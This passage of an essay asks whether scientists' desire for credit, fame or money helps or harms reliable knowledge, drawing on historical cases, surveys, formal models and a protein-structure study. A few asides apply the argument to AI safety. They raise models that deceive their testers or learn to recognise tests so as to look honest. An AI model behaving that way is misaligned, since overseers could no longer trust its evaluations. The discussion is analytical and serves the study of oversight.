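AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, also needed its researchers to get the right answer. Its exchanges depended on mechanical switches and its long-distance lines on vacuum tubes, which used a lot of power and burned out. In December 1947 John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, at the company's Bell Labs, made the first working transistor, a small piece of semiconductor that could amplify a signal. William Shockley, who led their group, resented having had no part in the decisive experiment. Out of jealousy, he worked for weeks, mostly in secret, on his own design, which was better and proved easier to manufacture. His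 jealousy also drove away Bardeen, one of Bell Labs' best physicists, who left in 1951 after Shockley had kept him away from the most interesting work.

In 1952 AT&T's Bell Labs charged about forty other companies $25,000 each to teach their engineers to make transistors. The companies didn't have to trust AT&T, because they could see for themselves whether the transistors worked.

The race to sequence the human genome came closest to a contest between motives. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter became head of Celera, a new company that planned to sell access to its data on human DNA. He said it would finish in 2001, four years before the publicly funded Human Genome Project was due to finish. The public project responded by moving up its schedule. The two sides announced drafts together at the White House in June 2000 and published them in February 2001.

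Both drafts were useful but had many gaps. Both teams also estimated roughly 26,000 to 40,000 genes, far fewer than the 100,000 that many biologists had expected but still more than the current figure of about 20,000. A company that wanted revenue and a public project committed to free data made much the same mistake, so the profit motive probably doesn't explain it.

The public project put its data online within a day and Celera used them, so the contest was not a clean test of Celera's method. Leaders of the public project argued in 2002 that Celera's genome relied too heavily on theirs to count as an independent result, but Celera's scientists denied this.

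The clearest harm from the profit motive was to later research, because ownership can reduce the good that even accurate data do. Celera restricted the use of its sequences until the public project had sequenced the same genes. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, the economist Heidi Williams (2013) found 20 to 30 per cent less subsequent research and product development on genes that Celera had held in this way than on genes that had always been public.

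### Cavendish, who didn't publish, and Schön, who made it up

Cavendish, the shy man in the water dispute, was one of the richest people in England and needed neither a salary nor a patron. He seems to have cared little whether anyone knew about his findings. In the early 1770s he showed that the force between electric charges weakens with the square of the distance. In 1781 he used the strength of the shocks he felt to measure current, and found that the current through a conductor is proportional to the voltage. He published neither result. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the first in 1785 and Georg Ohm the second in 1827, and the laws are named after them. James Clerk Maxwell published Cavendish's electrical papers in 1879.

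The University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts how Merton used this case to argue that discoveries don't depend on individual geniuses, since other people later rediscovered what Cavendish had found. Rediscovery limits the damage, but a delay of 46 years for Ohm's law is still considerable. A stronger desire for fame might have led Cavendish to publish more, but he may have held back from shyness or perfectionism rather than a lack of ambition. He did publish the work that satisfied him, including a measurement of the Earth's density in 1798 that was within about 1 per cent of the modern value.

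Jan Hendrik Schön joined Bell Labs in the late 1990s and reported many spectacular results, including transistors made from single molecules. In 2001 he was publishing a paper about every eight days. Other laboratories spent much time and money trying to repeat the work and failed, but their failures proved little, because his admirers could say that he was better at making the samples. In the spring of 2002, physicists elsewhere noticed that graphs from supposedly different experiments contained identical random noise, which real measurements would almost never produce.

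Bell Labs asked a committee of outside scientists, chaired by the Stanford physicist Malcolm Beasley, to investigate. The committee examined 24 allegations and found misconduct in 16. Schön had kept no proper laboratory notebooks and had deleted most of his raw data, and none of his working devices survived. He admitted mistakes but insisted that he had seen the effects he reported, so it isn't certain how much he was motivated by fame and how much he was faking evidence for things he believed. Bell Labs dismissed him in September 2002, and *Science* and *Nature* retracted many of his papers.

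Schön and the inventors of the transistor worked on related devices at Bell Labs, half a century apart. In both periods the laboratory had commercial reasons to want a breakthrough, and its physicists could hope for a Nobel Prize. Someone who knew only these incentives couldn't have told which results to believe. However, forty other companies had the transistor within five years of its invention, while nobody outside Bell Labs had a working version of Schön's devices.

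### What ordinary scientists want

Newton and Watson may have been unusual even among scientists, so surveys of less famous scientists are a useful check. *The Price of Silence*, by the economists Sauermann and Roach, builds on a 2004 paper by Scott Stern about whether scientists accept lower pay for the freedom to publish. Comparing salaries across firms can't settle this, because firms that encourage publishing may also hire better scientists and pay them more. Stern therefore looked at biologists who had received several job offers before accepting one, and compared each person's offers. The offers that allowed more science came with lower pay. This pattern depended on comparing offers to the same person, and it remained when he left out the offers from universities.

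On average, scientists will give up money to publish. They may not do it for love of truth, though, since the reputation they gain can bring a higher salary later.

Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at firms that differed only in their rules on publishing. Some wanted a lot more money to give up publishing, others cared little, and a few seemed to regard it as a chore. More able scientists tended to care more, so a firm that keeps its results secret may have to pay heavily for talent or settle for less of it. It may also end up with the scientists who mind secrecy least. The jobs were hypothetical, though, and so easier to turn down than real ones.

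Lam (2010), in *What motivates academic scientists to engage in research commercialization*, asked about money more directly. She divided motives into "gold" (income), "ribbon" (reputation and career) and "puzzle" (the satisfaction of the work). She interviewed 36 scientists at five British research universities and surveyed about 3,100, of whom 734 replied. Those who had worked with industry rated eight reasons for doing so. The table gives the percentage who called each reason important or very important, separately for scientists who had only collaborated with companies and for those who had also patented, licensed or started a business.

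| Reason for working with industry | Collaborated only | Also commercialised their research |
|---|---|---|
| Funding and other research resources | 80% | 86% |
| Applying research results | 57% | 84% |
| Intellectual curiosity | 57% | 62% |
| Making their research more visible | 43% | 52% |
| Personal income | 17% | 38% |

Lam concluded that money plays a relatively small part. Her figures on what most scientists say they want support this, but money appears more important when commercial scientists are compared with the rest. She used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each motive while holding the others constant. Among the motives, personal income was the strongest predictor of commercial activity, closely followed by the desire to apply knowledge.

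The scientists may also have understated their interest in money. Lam noticed that interviewees with more traditional views of academic life became uneasy when she raised the subject. Some laughed it off with remarks about school fees and mortgages. One company founder said that money mattered less to him but that his wife might answer differently. Others were blunt. A computer scientist told her that the point of a company is to make money and that it is nothing like another line on a CV.

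An American study suggests that money matters even less. Lab Manager's *Why Academic Scientists Engage in Commercial Activities* reports that Henry Sauermann, Wesley Cohen and Paula Stephan found almost no association between academics' interest in money and their patent applications. They put more weight on motives such as social impact. The two studies may not conflict, since Lam counted start-ups as well as patents and asked people about their motives after the fact.

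The most common motive in Lam's survey, research funding, is hard to separate from gold, because it is also money even if none of it reaches the scientist's own bank account. A professor who would never take a bribe may still hesitate to annoy the company that pays for her laboratory. These surveys show how common mixed motives are, but none of them measured whether scientists with one motive did more accurate work than scientists with another.

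### What a list of famous successes can prove

Historians remember Newton because he was right. A list of great discoveries by ambitious people leaves out the ambitious people who discovered nothing or got it wrong, so it would look much the same even if ambition did science a great deal of harm.

Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 scientists want fame and 100 don't, and that wanting fame halves a scientist's chance of making a great discovery, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The scientists who want fame will make nine great discoveries and the others two. Anyone who studied the eleven discoverers would find that nine wanted fame, and might well conclude that wanting fame helps. Real lists of great discoverers are probably even more lopsided, since scientists who don't care about recognition, like Cavendish, are less likely to publish and so less likely to be listed.

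Nor can these cases show how far to trust an interested expert, because a list of true discoveries leaves out every false alarm.

The cases do refute a stronger claim, often made in arguments about AI, that work done for fame or money can't be good. One counterexample would be enough, and there are many. They are weaker evidence that ambition produced the discoveries. Newton had the calculus, and Darwin had natural selection, long before a rival appeared. Rivalry affected when Darwin published and how bitterly Newton argued. Dynomight makes a similar point about DNA, whose structure Pauling, Franklin or someone else would soon have solved if Watson and Crick had never tried. On that view, their ambition brought the discovery forward by perhaps a year or two.

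Ambition did harm even in the cases that turned out well. Newton corrupted an official inquiry, Franklin never learned how much Watson and Crick owed to her data, and Celera's restrictions held back research on some genes. Scientific American's 2012 editorial *Intense Competition among Scientists Has Gotten out of Hand* calls credit "the currency of science" and says that the priority rule has mostly worked well. But it also says that competition leads to secrecy, sloppy work and fraud, and that these harms may have begun to outweigh the benefits as grants became harder to win.

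Besides ambition, the successes have in common that other people could check the results without trusting the person who announced them, and usually had a reason to try. Kepler could look for the moons, Fisher could work through the mathematics, and an engineer could build a transistor. Often the reward also depended on the result being true, as it did for Guinness and AT&T. Natural selection fits this pattern least well, and it took about seventy years to win general acceptance.

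Successes alone can't show that checking keeps scientists honest, because a discovery counts as a success only after somebody has confirmed it. Corrected errors are better evidence. Franklin rejected the first model of DNA, Watson and Crick caught Pauling's mistake, Huygens corrected Galileo on Saturn, and outside physicists exposed Schön. Most of these people wanted credit as much as those they corrected, and they could get it by being right about something that both sides could examine. Nobody knows how many errors survive where outsiders can't see the data. Schön's lasted for years, even though his field was full of capable rivals who could see his published graphs. AI companies release less than that about some of their internal tests.

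## How can self-interested researchers produce reliable knowledge together?

Historical cases can't settle whether ambition helps science, so some philosophers have turned to mathematical models, mostly since about 1990. They imagine a community of scientists, give its members a motive such as finding the truth or getting credit, and work out what the community would discover.

Several of these models support the "invisible hand" argument, named after Adam Smith's idea that merchants who seek their own profit can benefit society without meaning to. *Can economic approaches to science do away with epistemic virtue?* by Uygun Tunc and Pritchard sets out the argument before criticising it. Scientists want credit, and they get it only if their colleagues accept and use their work. A scientist who builds on a colleague's mistake risks her own credit, so she has a selfish reason to look for mistakes.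 On this view, scientists correct each other's errors even if none of them cares much about truth.

### Why credit can spread researchers across methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, considers a case in which the evidence favours one theory over its rival by 51 to 49. If every scientist works on the better-supported theory, nobody works on the other, which is almost as likely to be true. Something similar nearly happened in geology. Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift required a force strong enough to move the continents, and in the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have proved that none existed. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on the theory anyway. Kitcher thinks their stubbornness helped geology, even if it was unreasonable.

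To study the puzzle precisely, Kitcher imagined chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can analyse X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work. Each extra chemist improves a method's chances, but by less than the one before. If n chemists use a method, its chance of success is:

p(n) = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited effort, e is about 2.718, and k measures how quickly adding workers raises the method's chance of success. Kitcher calls this formula a return function. To simplify the algebra, he assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so the community's chance of finding the structure is the sum of the two methods' chances.

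The community does best when it can't gain by moving anyone from one method to the other. Suppose that n of its N chemists use X-rays. If p1 is the value of p for X-rays and p2 the value for model-building, one more chemist helps both methods equally when p1 × e^(−kn) = p2 × e^(−k(N−n)). Taking logarithms gives the best number of X-ray users:

n = (kN + ln p1 − ln p2) ÷ 2k

Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.2, p1 is 0.6 and p2 is 0.3. The formula gives 11.7, so 12 chemists should use X-rays and 8 should build models. Their chance of finding the structure is then about 0.79. But if each chemist wants to use the method most likely to find the truth, all 20 will choose X-rays, and the chance falls to 0.59.

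Now suppose that the chemists care only about a prize for the discovery. Kitcher assumes that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it, so each chemist's chance is p(n) ÷ n, which falls as more chemists use the same method. If all 20 use X-rays, each has a 2.9 per cent chance of the prize. The first to switch to model-building raises her chance to 5.4 per cent. Others will follow her until nobody can gain by switching, which happens when 15 use X-rays and 5 build models.

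| What each chemist wants | Use X-rays | Build models | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| To use the likeliest method | 20 | 0 | 0.59 |
| To win the prize | 15 | 5 | 0.76 |
| (Best possible split) | 12 | 8 | 0.79 |

Kitcher also gives a shortcut for calculating the credit-seekers' split, n = p1N ÷ (p1 + p2). In this example, it yields about 13 chemists on X-rays, but it is accurate only when extra workers raise the chance of success faster than they do here.

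The credit-seekers fall slightly short of the best split because a chemist who joins a popular method takes part of her chance of the prize from the people already using it. With 12 chemists on X-rays, a thirteenth would have a 4.3 per cent chance of winning but would raise the method's chance of success by only one percentage point. If she built models instead, she would raise that method's chance of success by 1.3 points but would have only a 3 per cent chance of winning.

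Kitcher's truth-seekers behave rather oddly, though, because they ignore what everyone else is doing. *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"*, a forum post about his paper, objects that people who care about truth would also be drawn to neglected methods, because there is more left to discover. The arithmetic supports this objection, since if each of the 20 chemists chose the method where she would add most to the community's chance of success, they would split 12 and 8 and have a better chance than the credit-seekers. Kitcher recognised that altruists could do this, but thought that it was a different ideal from what philosophers usually mean by rationality. His model shows that ambition can partly replace altruism when altruism is scarce.

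Ambition can also keep all researchers on one method when the community would do better if some switched. Some methods achieve little until enough people work on them. Suppose six chemists can get everything possible out of either method, but a lone chemist achieves very little. With p1 and p2 as before, Kitcher's formula for such cases gives each of 20 X-ray users a 3 per cent chance of the prize. A chemist who switches to model building alone has only a 2.2 per cent chance, so nobody switches. If two switch together, each has a 3.9 per cent chance. Others then follow until six are building models, and the community's chance of success rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Kitcher concluded that science may benefit from powerful laboratory heads who can take their students with them when they change direction.

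### Why the first discoverer gets everything

The priority rule gives credit for a discovery only to whoever makes it first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defends the rule as a way to direct effort to where society needs it, though it can seem unfair to someone who worked just as hard and made the same discovery a week later. Society gains a lot from the first success and usually little from the second, since chemists don't need to discover a molecule's structure twice. If scientists earned credit for effort or talent, they could earn as much on an overcrowded method as on a neglected one. Because they earn it only for being first, they have to weigh how promising a line of research is against how many rivals are already pursuing it.

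In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider (2021) object that individual scientists, rather than a central authority, hand out this credit. They give it to whoever they believe was first, and they haven't heard of everyone. For example, social scientists named a well-known model of how neighbourhoods become segregated after Thomas Schelling, although James Sakoda had published a more general version in the previous issue of the same journal, based on a dissertation from about twenty years earlier. Nobody cheated, but Schelling later wrote a widely read book. Rubin and Schneider argue that differences in who knows whom can put minorities at a disadvantage and keep scientists from dividing up work in the best way. A chemist who expects a famous rival to get the credit, for instance, has less reason to try a neglected method.

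### Will credit-seekers share their results?

The priority rule also seems to reward secrecy. In 1610 Galileo used an anagram to announce what he had seen around Saturn, which let him claim priority later without helping his rivals. In *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, Strevens (2017) argues that the rule strongly discourages competing teams from sharing information before one of them has won. All scientists would be better off if everyone shared, but each can gain by keeping quiet. Strevens therefore thinks it is in their common interest to agree on a norm of sharing and enforce it.

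Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, argues that scientists often have a selfish reason to share their results even without an agreement to do so. ("Communism" is Merton's name for the norm that discoveries belong to everyone.) Scientists can often divide a large discovery into steps and publish each one. In Heesen's model, they race through the steps of a project in order. Whoever completes a step can publish the result, which earns credit but lets everyone else start on the next step, or hide it and get a head start.

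Suppose that two scientists are working on a project with two steps, each worth 16 units of credit, and that one of them works three times as fast as the other. If both publish each step immediately, they can expect 24 and 8 units. If only the slower scientist hides her first step, her expected credit falls to 5.75, because her rival will probably catch up and claim it. If only the faster one hides his, his expected credit falls to 23.25, so neither gains by secrecy. Heesen proved that the same is true for any number of scientists and steps, provided that credit is proportional to difficulty or favours the earlier steps. Scientists in his model also learn to share without being brilliant strategists, if they occasionally try something different and stick with it when it earns them more credit.

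The result changes if the last step earns too much. Suppose the scientists are equally fast and the second step takes a third as long as the first but still earns 16 units. Each can expect 16 units if both publish, but a scientist who hides her first step while her rival publishes can expect 17. Both will therefore hide their first step. The physicists Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes took this kind of risk when they published the theory of the laser. They lost the race to build a working laser, at least partly because their paper had encouraged other teams.

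Heesen's explanation covers only results big enough to publish. Surveys he cites found that over 90 per cent of scientists accept a norm of sharing, but they share much less of their raw data and the details of their methods. A sceptical outsider needs these most to check a claim. Heesen suggests giving scientists credit for sharing them too.

### Why someone who cares about truth might lie

Bright (2016) argues in *On fraud* that making scientists care more about truth could make fraud more common. People often propose this as a remedy because they blame fraud on the desire for credit.

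In his model, several scholars investigate the same question, such as whether raising the minimum wage increases unemployment. Each gets evidence that nobody else can see, and then publishes an answer. The community accepts the most popular answer. Bright counts it as fraud when a scholar publishes an answer that differs from the one her own evidence gave. He compares three types of scholar:

- A credit-seeker wants the community to accept the answer she published, whether or not it is true.
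- A truth-seeker wants the community to accept the true answer, whoever published it.
- A mixed scholar wants the community to accept the true answer and wants to have published it herself.

Suppose one of three economists has data showing that the minimum wage doesn't increase unemployment, but she distrusts the data and believes the minimum wage does increase it. She also thinks fraud carries a small risk of punishment. What she publishes depends on her motive and on what her two colleagues have published.

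| Her motive | Colleagues disagree, so her answer decides | Both colleagues say that unemployment rises |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Reports her data honestly | Lies |
| Truth | Lies | Reports her data honestly |
| Both | Lies | Lies |

When her two colleagues disagree, the credit-seeker will be on the winning side whatever she says, so she has no reason to risk lying. The truth-seeker expects an honest report to lead everyone to the wrong answer, and may risk what Bright calls a noble lie to prevent this. When the colleagues agree, the truth-seeker has no reason to lie because she can't change the outcome, but the credit-seeker lies to join the winning side.

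In this example, caring about truth prevents only the lie that would not have changed what the community believes. Bright's general results follow the same pattern and suggest that the most influential scientists would face the strongest temptation to tell noble lies. He also proved that mixed scholars are tempted in more situations than pure truth-seekers. This partly supports the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who argued in 1898 that science should have no aim except truth. Truth-seekers who completely trusted their own data would have no reason to lie, but Bright doesn't recommend such trust because they would have to ignore everyone else's data.

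Bright's historical parallel is the makers of scientific atlases in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. They drew idealised plants and crystals instead of the specimens in front of them, for fear that readers would mistake one specimen's quirks for features of the species. They did this openly, and other scientists approved. A scientist who quietly "corrected" her data for the same reason today would be committing misconduct.

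Bright's economist can publish only an answer, but a real economist could publish her data and explain why she distrusts them. That would remove much of the temptation to lie if her readers paid attention to the explanation. A truth-seeker who thought about the long run would also realise that people stop believing a field whose members lie for good causes. Bright doesn't claim to know how often scientists face situations where a noble lie would be tempting, so his model can't show that truth-seekers lie more than credit-seekers.

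Bright's model may also understate the danger from credit-seekers, because its scholars publish only once. Zollman (2019), in *The Scientific Ponzi Scheme*, points out that success in science brings resources, which bring more success, so someone who fakes an impressive result early in her career may benefit from it for years. Zollman argues that this makes fraud more attractive and much harder to prevent.

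Bright doesn't write about AI, but his argument seems to apply to people who believe a cause is urgent. Suppose a researcher is convinced that a new AI model deceives its testers. Her experiment finds no deception, but she thinks the experiment was too weak to detect it. Officials will decide next week whether the company may release the model, and she is the expert they trust most. If she reports the result plainly, they may approve a model that she believes is dangerous, so she may be tempted to omit the experiment or call it inconclusive. A researcher who mainly wanted a publication would have less reason to hide the result.

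Someone convinced that AI will soon cure diseases faces the opposite temptation. If her experiment does find deception, and she believes the result is a fluke that will frighten officials into delaying the model, she may want to withhold it. In both cases, urgency strengthens the temptation because there seems to be no time for others to correct the mistake. This doesn't show that anyone in AI safety has done such a thing, but it is a reason not to treat sincere concern about AI as a guarantee of honest reporting.

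### What rewards can't do

Other models are less favourable to credit. In *The Credit Economy and the Economic Rationality of Science*, Zollman found that the desire for credit may make scientists work harder but may also lead them to the wrong research programmes. According to the published paper's abstract on PhilArchive, scientists who want both truth and credit are the most rational in many situations, but not all. In both columns of the table above, these are the scientists who lie. The two results are compatible because Bright studied only honesty, while Zollman also considered how much scientists work and what they work on.

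Heesen asks in *The credit incentive to be a maverick* whether rewards could produce a good mixture of scientists who take big risks and scientists who make small, reliable advances. In his model, a scientist's credit per year is the importance of her projects multiplied by their chance of success and by how quickly she finishes them. She can improve one of these only at the expense of the others. How much she has to give up depends on her abilities, so each scientist has one best choice. There is no reason why these choices should add up to the mixture that science needs.

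Bigger rewards for important work would lead nearly all scientists to take more risks, so a funder couldn't use them to encourage only some of the cautious ones. In Heesen's example, a cautious scientist aims for an importance of 0.38 and a bold one for 0.52. If rewards rise with the square of importance, the cautious scientist aims for 0.53 and the bold one for 0.64.

Rewards that solve one problem can make another worse. By Heesen's account, Strevens's argument about dividing up work requires credit in proportion to a discovery's importance. Heesen's own argument about sharing requires credit in proportion to the discovery's difficulty, and getting the right number of risk-takers probably requires something else. If a minor but difficult step opens the way to an easy and important one, no single scale of credit can meet both Strevens's and Heesen's requirements. Researchers' pursuit of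 credit may therefore solve each problem separately but not all of them at once.

Desmond argues in *Incentivizing Replication is Insufficient to Safeguard Default Trust* that peer review and collaboration depend on scientists' trust that their colleagues are trying to tell the truth, since reviewers mainly look for honest mistakes. Many reformers want to protect this trust by rewarding scientists for repeating experiments, but Desmond argues that this can't be enough if scientists only want credit.

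Scientists publish millions of articles a year and can repeat only a few of the experiments, so they will choose the important ones. Even then, the result may not settle whether the original claim was right. A scientist who wanted only credit could therefore safely make unreliable claims if they were too dull for anyone to check, or too vague or complicated for a repeated experiment to refute. Knowing this, her colleagues could trust her only when a claim was both important and easy to refute, and most claims aren't. Scientists trust each other more widely than that, so either many of them care about more than credit, as we would expect from Desmond's argument, or some of this trust is misplaced.

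Uygun Tunc and Pritchard make the broadest case for caring about truth. They complain that supporters of the invisible hand looked only at science's successes, although the same rewards existed when psychology and other fields produced many findings that later experiments failed to confirm. An honest careerist and a devoted truth-seeker will probably do equally good work in a field with sound methods. But if the field's methods are poor, the careerist will use whatever journals accept, while the truth-seeker may try to improve the methods or decline to draw a conclusion.

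Somebody also has to repair the rules when scientists learn to exploit them. Uygun Tunc and Pritchard argue that a system of rewards can't reliably motivate its own repair, so a significant proportion of scientists must care about truth for its own sake, though they don't say how large a proportion. *An economic model of scientific rules* (2006) is more optimistic, arguing that scientists who seek recognition have an interest in adopting strict methods. But it also finds that they would adopt stricter ones if they valued truth as well. So a community can probably tolerate many members who mainly want credit, as long as they aren't the only people running its journals, grants and tests.

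### When nobody can recognise the right answer

Ambition helps Kitcher's chemists because he assumes, in passing, that every answer is "recognizably either correct or incorrect", so they can win the prize only by being right. When he turns from methods to theories, he assumes that any theory that overcomes all its known problems is true, and admits that this is very optimistic.

Suppose instead that model-building can never find the true structure. Its p is still 0.3, but this is now the chance that it produces an elegant mistake that everyone will accept. Chemists who only want the prize can win it with the mistake, so fifteen still use X-rays and five still build models. Together they have a 0.57 chance of finding the true structure and a 0.19 chance of accepting a false one. If all 20 had used X-rays, they would have had a 0.59 chance of finding the true structure and no risk of accepting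 the mistake, so credit-seeking now makes the community less reliable.

The argument for the priority rule has the same weakness. A second discovery adds little only if the first was right. If the first might be wrong, repeating the work could be the most valuable thing a scientist could do, but she will get little credit for it.

In AI safety, some claimed solutions are much easier to check than others. Rivalry probably helps when researchers look for ways past a public chatbot's safeguards, because anyone can test whether an attack works, and a researcher gains more by finding a new kind of attack than by repeating an old one. It is much harder to tell whether a new training method has stopped a model from deceiving people, because a model that has become honest and one that has learned to recognise tests may give the same answers. A researcher can then earn credit for a convincing solution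 that doesn't work, and rivals who want to prove her wrong may have no agreed way to do it.

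## When does competition for credit lower quality?

In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) tested whether scientists do worse work when they fear that a rival will publish first. They used data from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where structural biologists deposit the three-dimensional protein shapes they have worked out. The archive scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental evidence. Most fields have no easy way to measure how well a study was carried out, as opposed to how important or famous it is.

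### Why a race makes scientists rush

Hill and Stein start with a model of two scientists who have the same idea. Each decides how much to spend on getting the project started, for instance on growing a protein crystal, and then how long to work on it before publishing. Extra time improves the result, but by less and less. Neither knows how far the other has got. A scientist picks the working time, m, that gives her the most expected credit:

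expected credit = e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × (π × winner's share + (1 − π) × loser's share)

P is the project's potential, the value of a perfect result. Q(m) is the fraction of that potential the researcher achieves by working for time m, π is her chance of finishing first, and r measures how much she minds waiting for credit. Working longer raises Q but lowers π.

A project's importance, P, multiplies everything else in the model, so it doesn't directly affect how long a scientist should work. But both scientists will spend more to get into a valuable project, so each is more likely to have a rival, which is a reason to hurry. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do their worst work on the most important projects.

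### What happened to the most important proteins

To find a protein's shape, researchers usually grow crystals of it, fire X-rays at them and build a model of the molecule that fits the resulting pattern. They can improve the result by spending longer on the crystals or on the model. Hill and Stein combined three scores into an index of quality:

- Resolution is the finest detail that shows up in the X-ray data.
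- R-free measures how badly the finished model fits the tenth or so of the data that the researcher set aside while building it.
- Ramachandran outliers are places where the protein's backbone bends at an implausible angle, which usually means that the model is wrong there.

The archive calculates or checks these scores itself, so researchers can't inflate them.

Hill and Stein also needed to know how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure from facts such as the protein's species, its gene and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in citation rank. Their measure of working time was also imprecise, because it began when researchers collected their X-ray data and left out the months spent growing crystals.

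They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. Researchers raced to solve about 10 per cent of the high-potential proteins, against 6 per cent of the others. They finished the high-potential proteins more than two months sooner, and the structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality. If the scores follow a bell curve, that drop would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile. This can matter for medicine because drug designers need fairly precise structures. By one common standard, about 35 per cent of the structures from ordinary laboratories were too blurred for drug design.

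The difficulty of solving important proteins seems to explain little of the quality gap. When Hill and Stein adjusted for each protein's size, which strongly predicts quality, the gap shrank by only a tenth. They still found a gap of about 0.5 standard deviations when they compared structures by the same lead researcher, so careless researchers choosing important proteins can't be the whole explanation.

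### Scientists with less reason to race

The best evidence that competition is responsible comes from structural genomics groups, which governments and other funders paid to determine the structures of a wide variety of proteins and make the results public. These groups had less reason to care about coming first, because they published papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other laboratories.

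Structural genomics groups and other scientists did about equally good work on the proteins with the least potential. As potential rose from the 10th to the 90th percentile, quality fell by about 0.3 standard deviations in the structural genomics groups and by about 0.7 among the other scientists. Hill and Stein attribute the difference of about 0.4 standard deviations to competition. They consider this estimate conservative because the structural genomics groups may have raced a little too.

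The structural genomics groups also had bigger teams than the other scientists and tended to choose smaller, less studied proteins. These differences can't explain why the gap was wider for more important proteins if they were the same at every level of importance. They could explain it if the groups avoided the important proteins that were hardest to solve, though adjusting for protein size again made little difference.

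Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment, which 309 structural biologists answered, about a tenth of those asked. They randomly assigned some to imagine a project that would probably appear in a top journal, and others to imagine one for a middling journal. The first group put the chance of having a rival at 72 per cent, and the second put it at 57 per cent. In another question, scientists who imagined that a rival was almost certain said they would finish in 11 months, while those who imagined they were almost certainly alone said 17 months.

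The scientists who imagined a rival also planned fewer checks, but they scored only 3.4 per cent lower on an index of six checks, including repeating key experiments and proofreading. That is a surprisingly small drop, given that they planned to spend a third less time. They may have meant to work longer hours, or they may have been reluctant to admit that they would skip checks. Replies from 8,237 scientists in ten fields showed broadly the same pattern, although structural biologists were unusually likely to expect rivals on important projects.

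### How much of the damage is permanent

Hill and Stein found that other scientists later recovered about 75 per cent of the quality lost to racing, judging by the best available structure of each protein. But the first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and researchers usually had to start again with new crystals.

Hurried work is easier to repair in some fields than in others. In 1960 the ornithologist Charles Sibley published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 species of bird. If he had rushed to publish with half as many species, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work.

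Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971 on improving existing protein structures. At $120,000 per structure, the cost is $2.3 billion for the 18,963 new versions that met their strictest definition and $6.6 billion for all 54,816 repeats. The higher figures probably overstate the cost of racing, because biologists also solve a protein's structure again for other reasons, such as to see how it binds to another molecule.

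The writer Matt Clancy discussed an early version of the study in *How bad is publish-or-perish for the quality of science?* He thought the harm was large enough to justify better incentives but not so large that science is irredeemably broken, since races cut working time from about 1.9 years to 1.7 rather than to, say, 0.5. That seems a fair reading, at least for a field where anyone can look up a structure's quality.

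### What it costs to lose a race

A scientist who loses a race keeps more of the credit than "winner takes all" implies. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found 1,611 races in which at least two teams had deposited structures of the same protein before any of the results became public. The losers had already finished their work, so they would have been first without their rivals.

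In one race to publish the structure of a protein complex, a team at Leiden University collected its data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, but the Irvine team deposited its structure a week earlier and published in *Science*. The Leiden team published in a more specialised journal, and its paper received 39 citations in five years, compared with 52 for Irvine's. The Leiden team reported that both teams had found essentially the same arrangement, so its work also provided an independent check on Irvine's result.

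On average, losing papers received 21 per cent fewer citations than winning ones, or 44 per cent of the pair's total. They were only 2.6 per cent less likely to be published, but nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one got 65 per cent of the pair's citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46 per cent. This supports Rubin and Schneider's point that credit depends on whom scientists have heard of.

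Hill and Stein then asked 822 structural biologists what they would expect if they had just finished a promising project. The table's middle column covers the real races most like the one in the question, those in which the losing team learned early that it had lost and at least one team published in a leading journal.

| | Scientists' guess | Similar races | All races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 8% | 3% |
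| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 98% | 85% |
| Citations lost by losing | 59% | 14% | 21% |

In Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025), Hill said of scientists who fear being scooped, "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not." Their fear has some basis, because scientists who lost a race received 20 per cent fewer citations to their later work, and novices received 34 per cent fewer.

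Exaggerated fear of finishing second can cause teams to rush even when the real rewards would not. Suppose each of two teams can stop after six months with 90 per cent of full quality, or after a year with full quality, and that a full-quality result is worth 100 points of credit. If only one team stops early, it has a three-in-four chance of finishing first. If both stop at the same time, their chances are equal.

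With the real split of citations, 56 to 44, a team whose rival takes the full year can expect 50 points if it does the same and about 48 if it rushes. Taking the full year is also the better choice if the rival rushes. But the scientists in the survey believed the split was about 71 to 29. Under that split, rushing would be worth about 54 points against a rival who takes the full year, and it would also be the better choice against a rival who rushes. Two teams that believe this both rush and get 45 points each, instead of the 50 they would get if both took the full year.

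### How bad methods can spread without bad intentions

The scientists Hill and Stein describe choose to hurry, but Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, show how research could get worse even if no scientist responded to incentives. Laboratories differ in their habits, successful ones train more of the next generation, and students copy their teachers. If careless habits produce more papers, they will spread.

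Their simulation has 100 laboratories, all perfectly honest, testing hypotheses of which one in ten is true. A laboratory has some power, W, which is its chance of detecting a true effect, and puts some effort, e, into avoiding mistakes, on a scale from 1 to 100. Two formulas describe the trade-off:

chance of a false positive = W ÷ (1 + (1 − W) × e)

chance of starting a study in a given period = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

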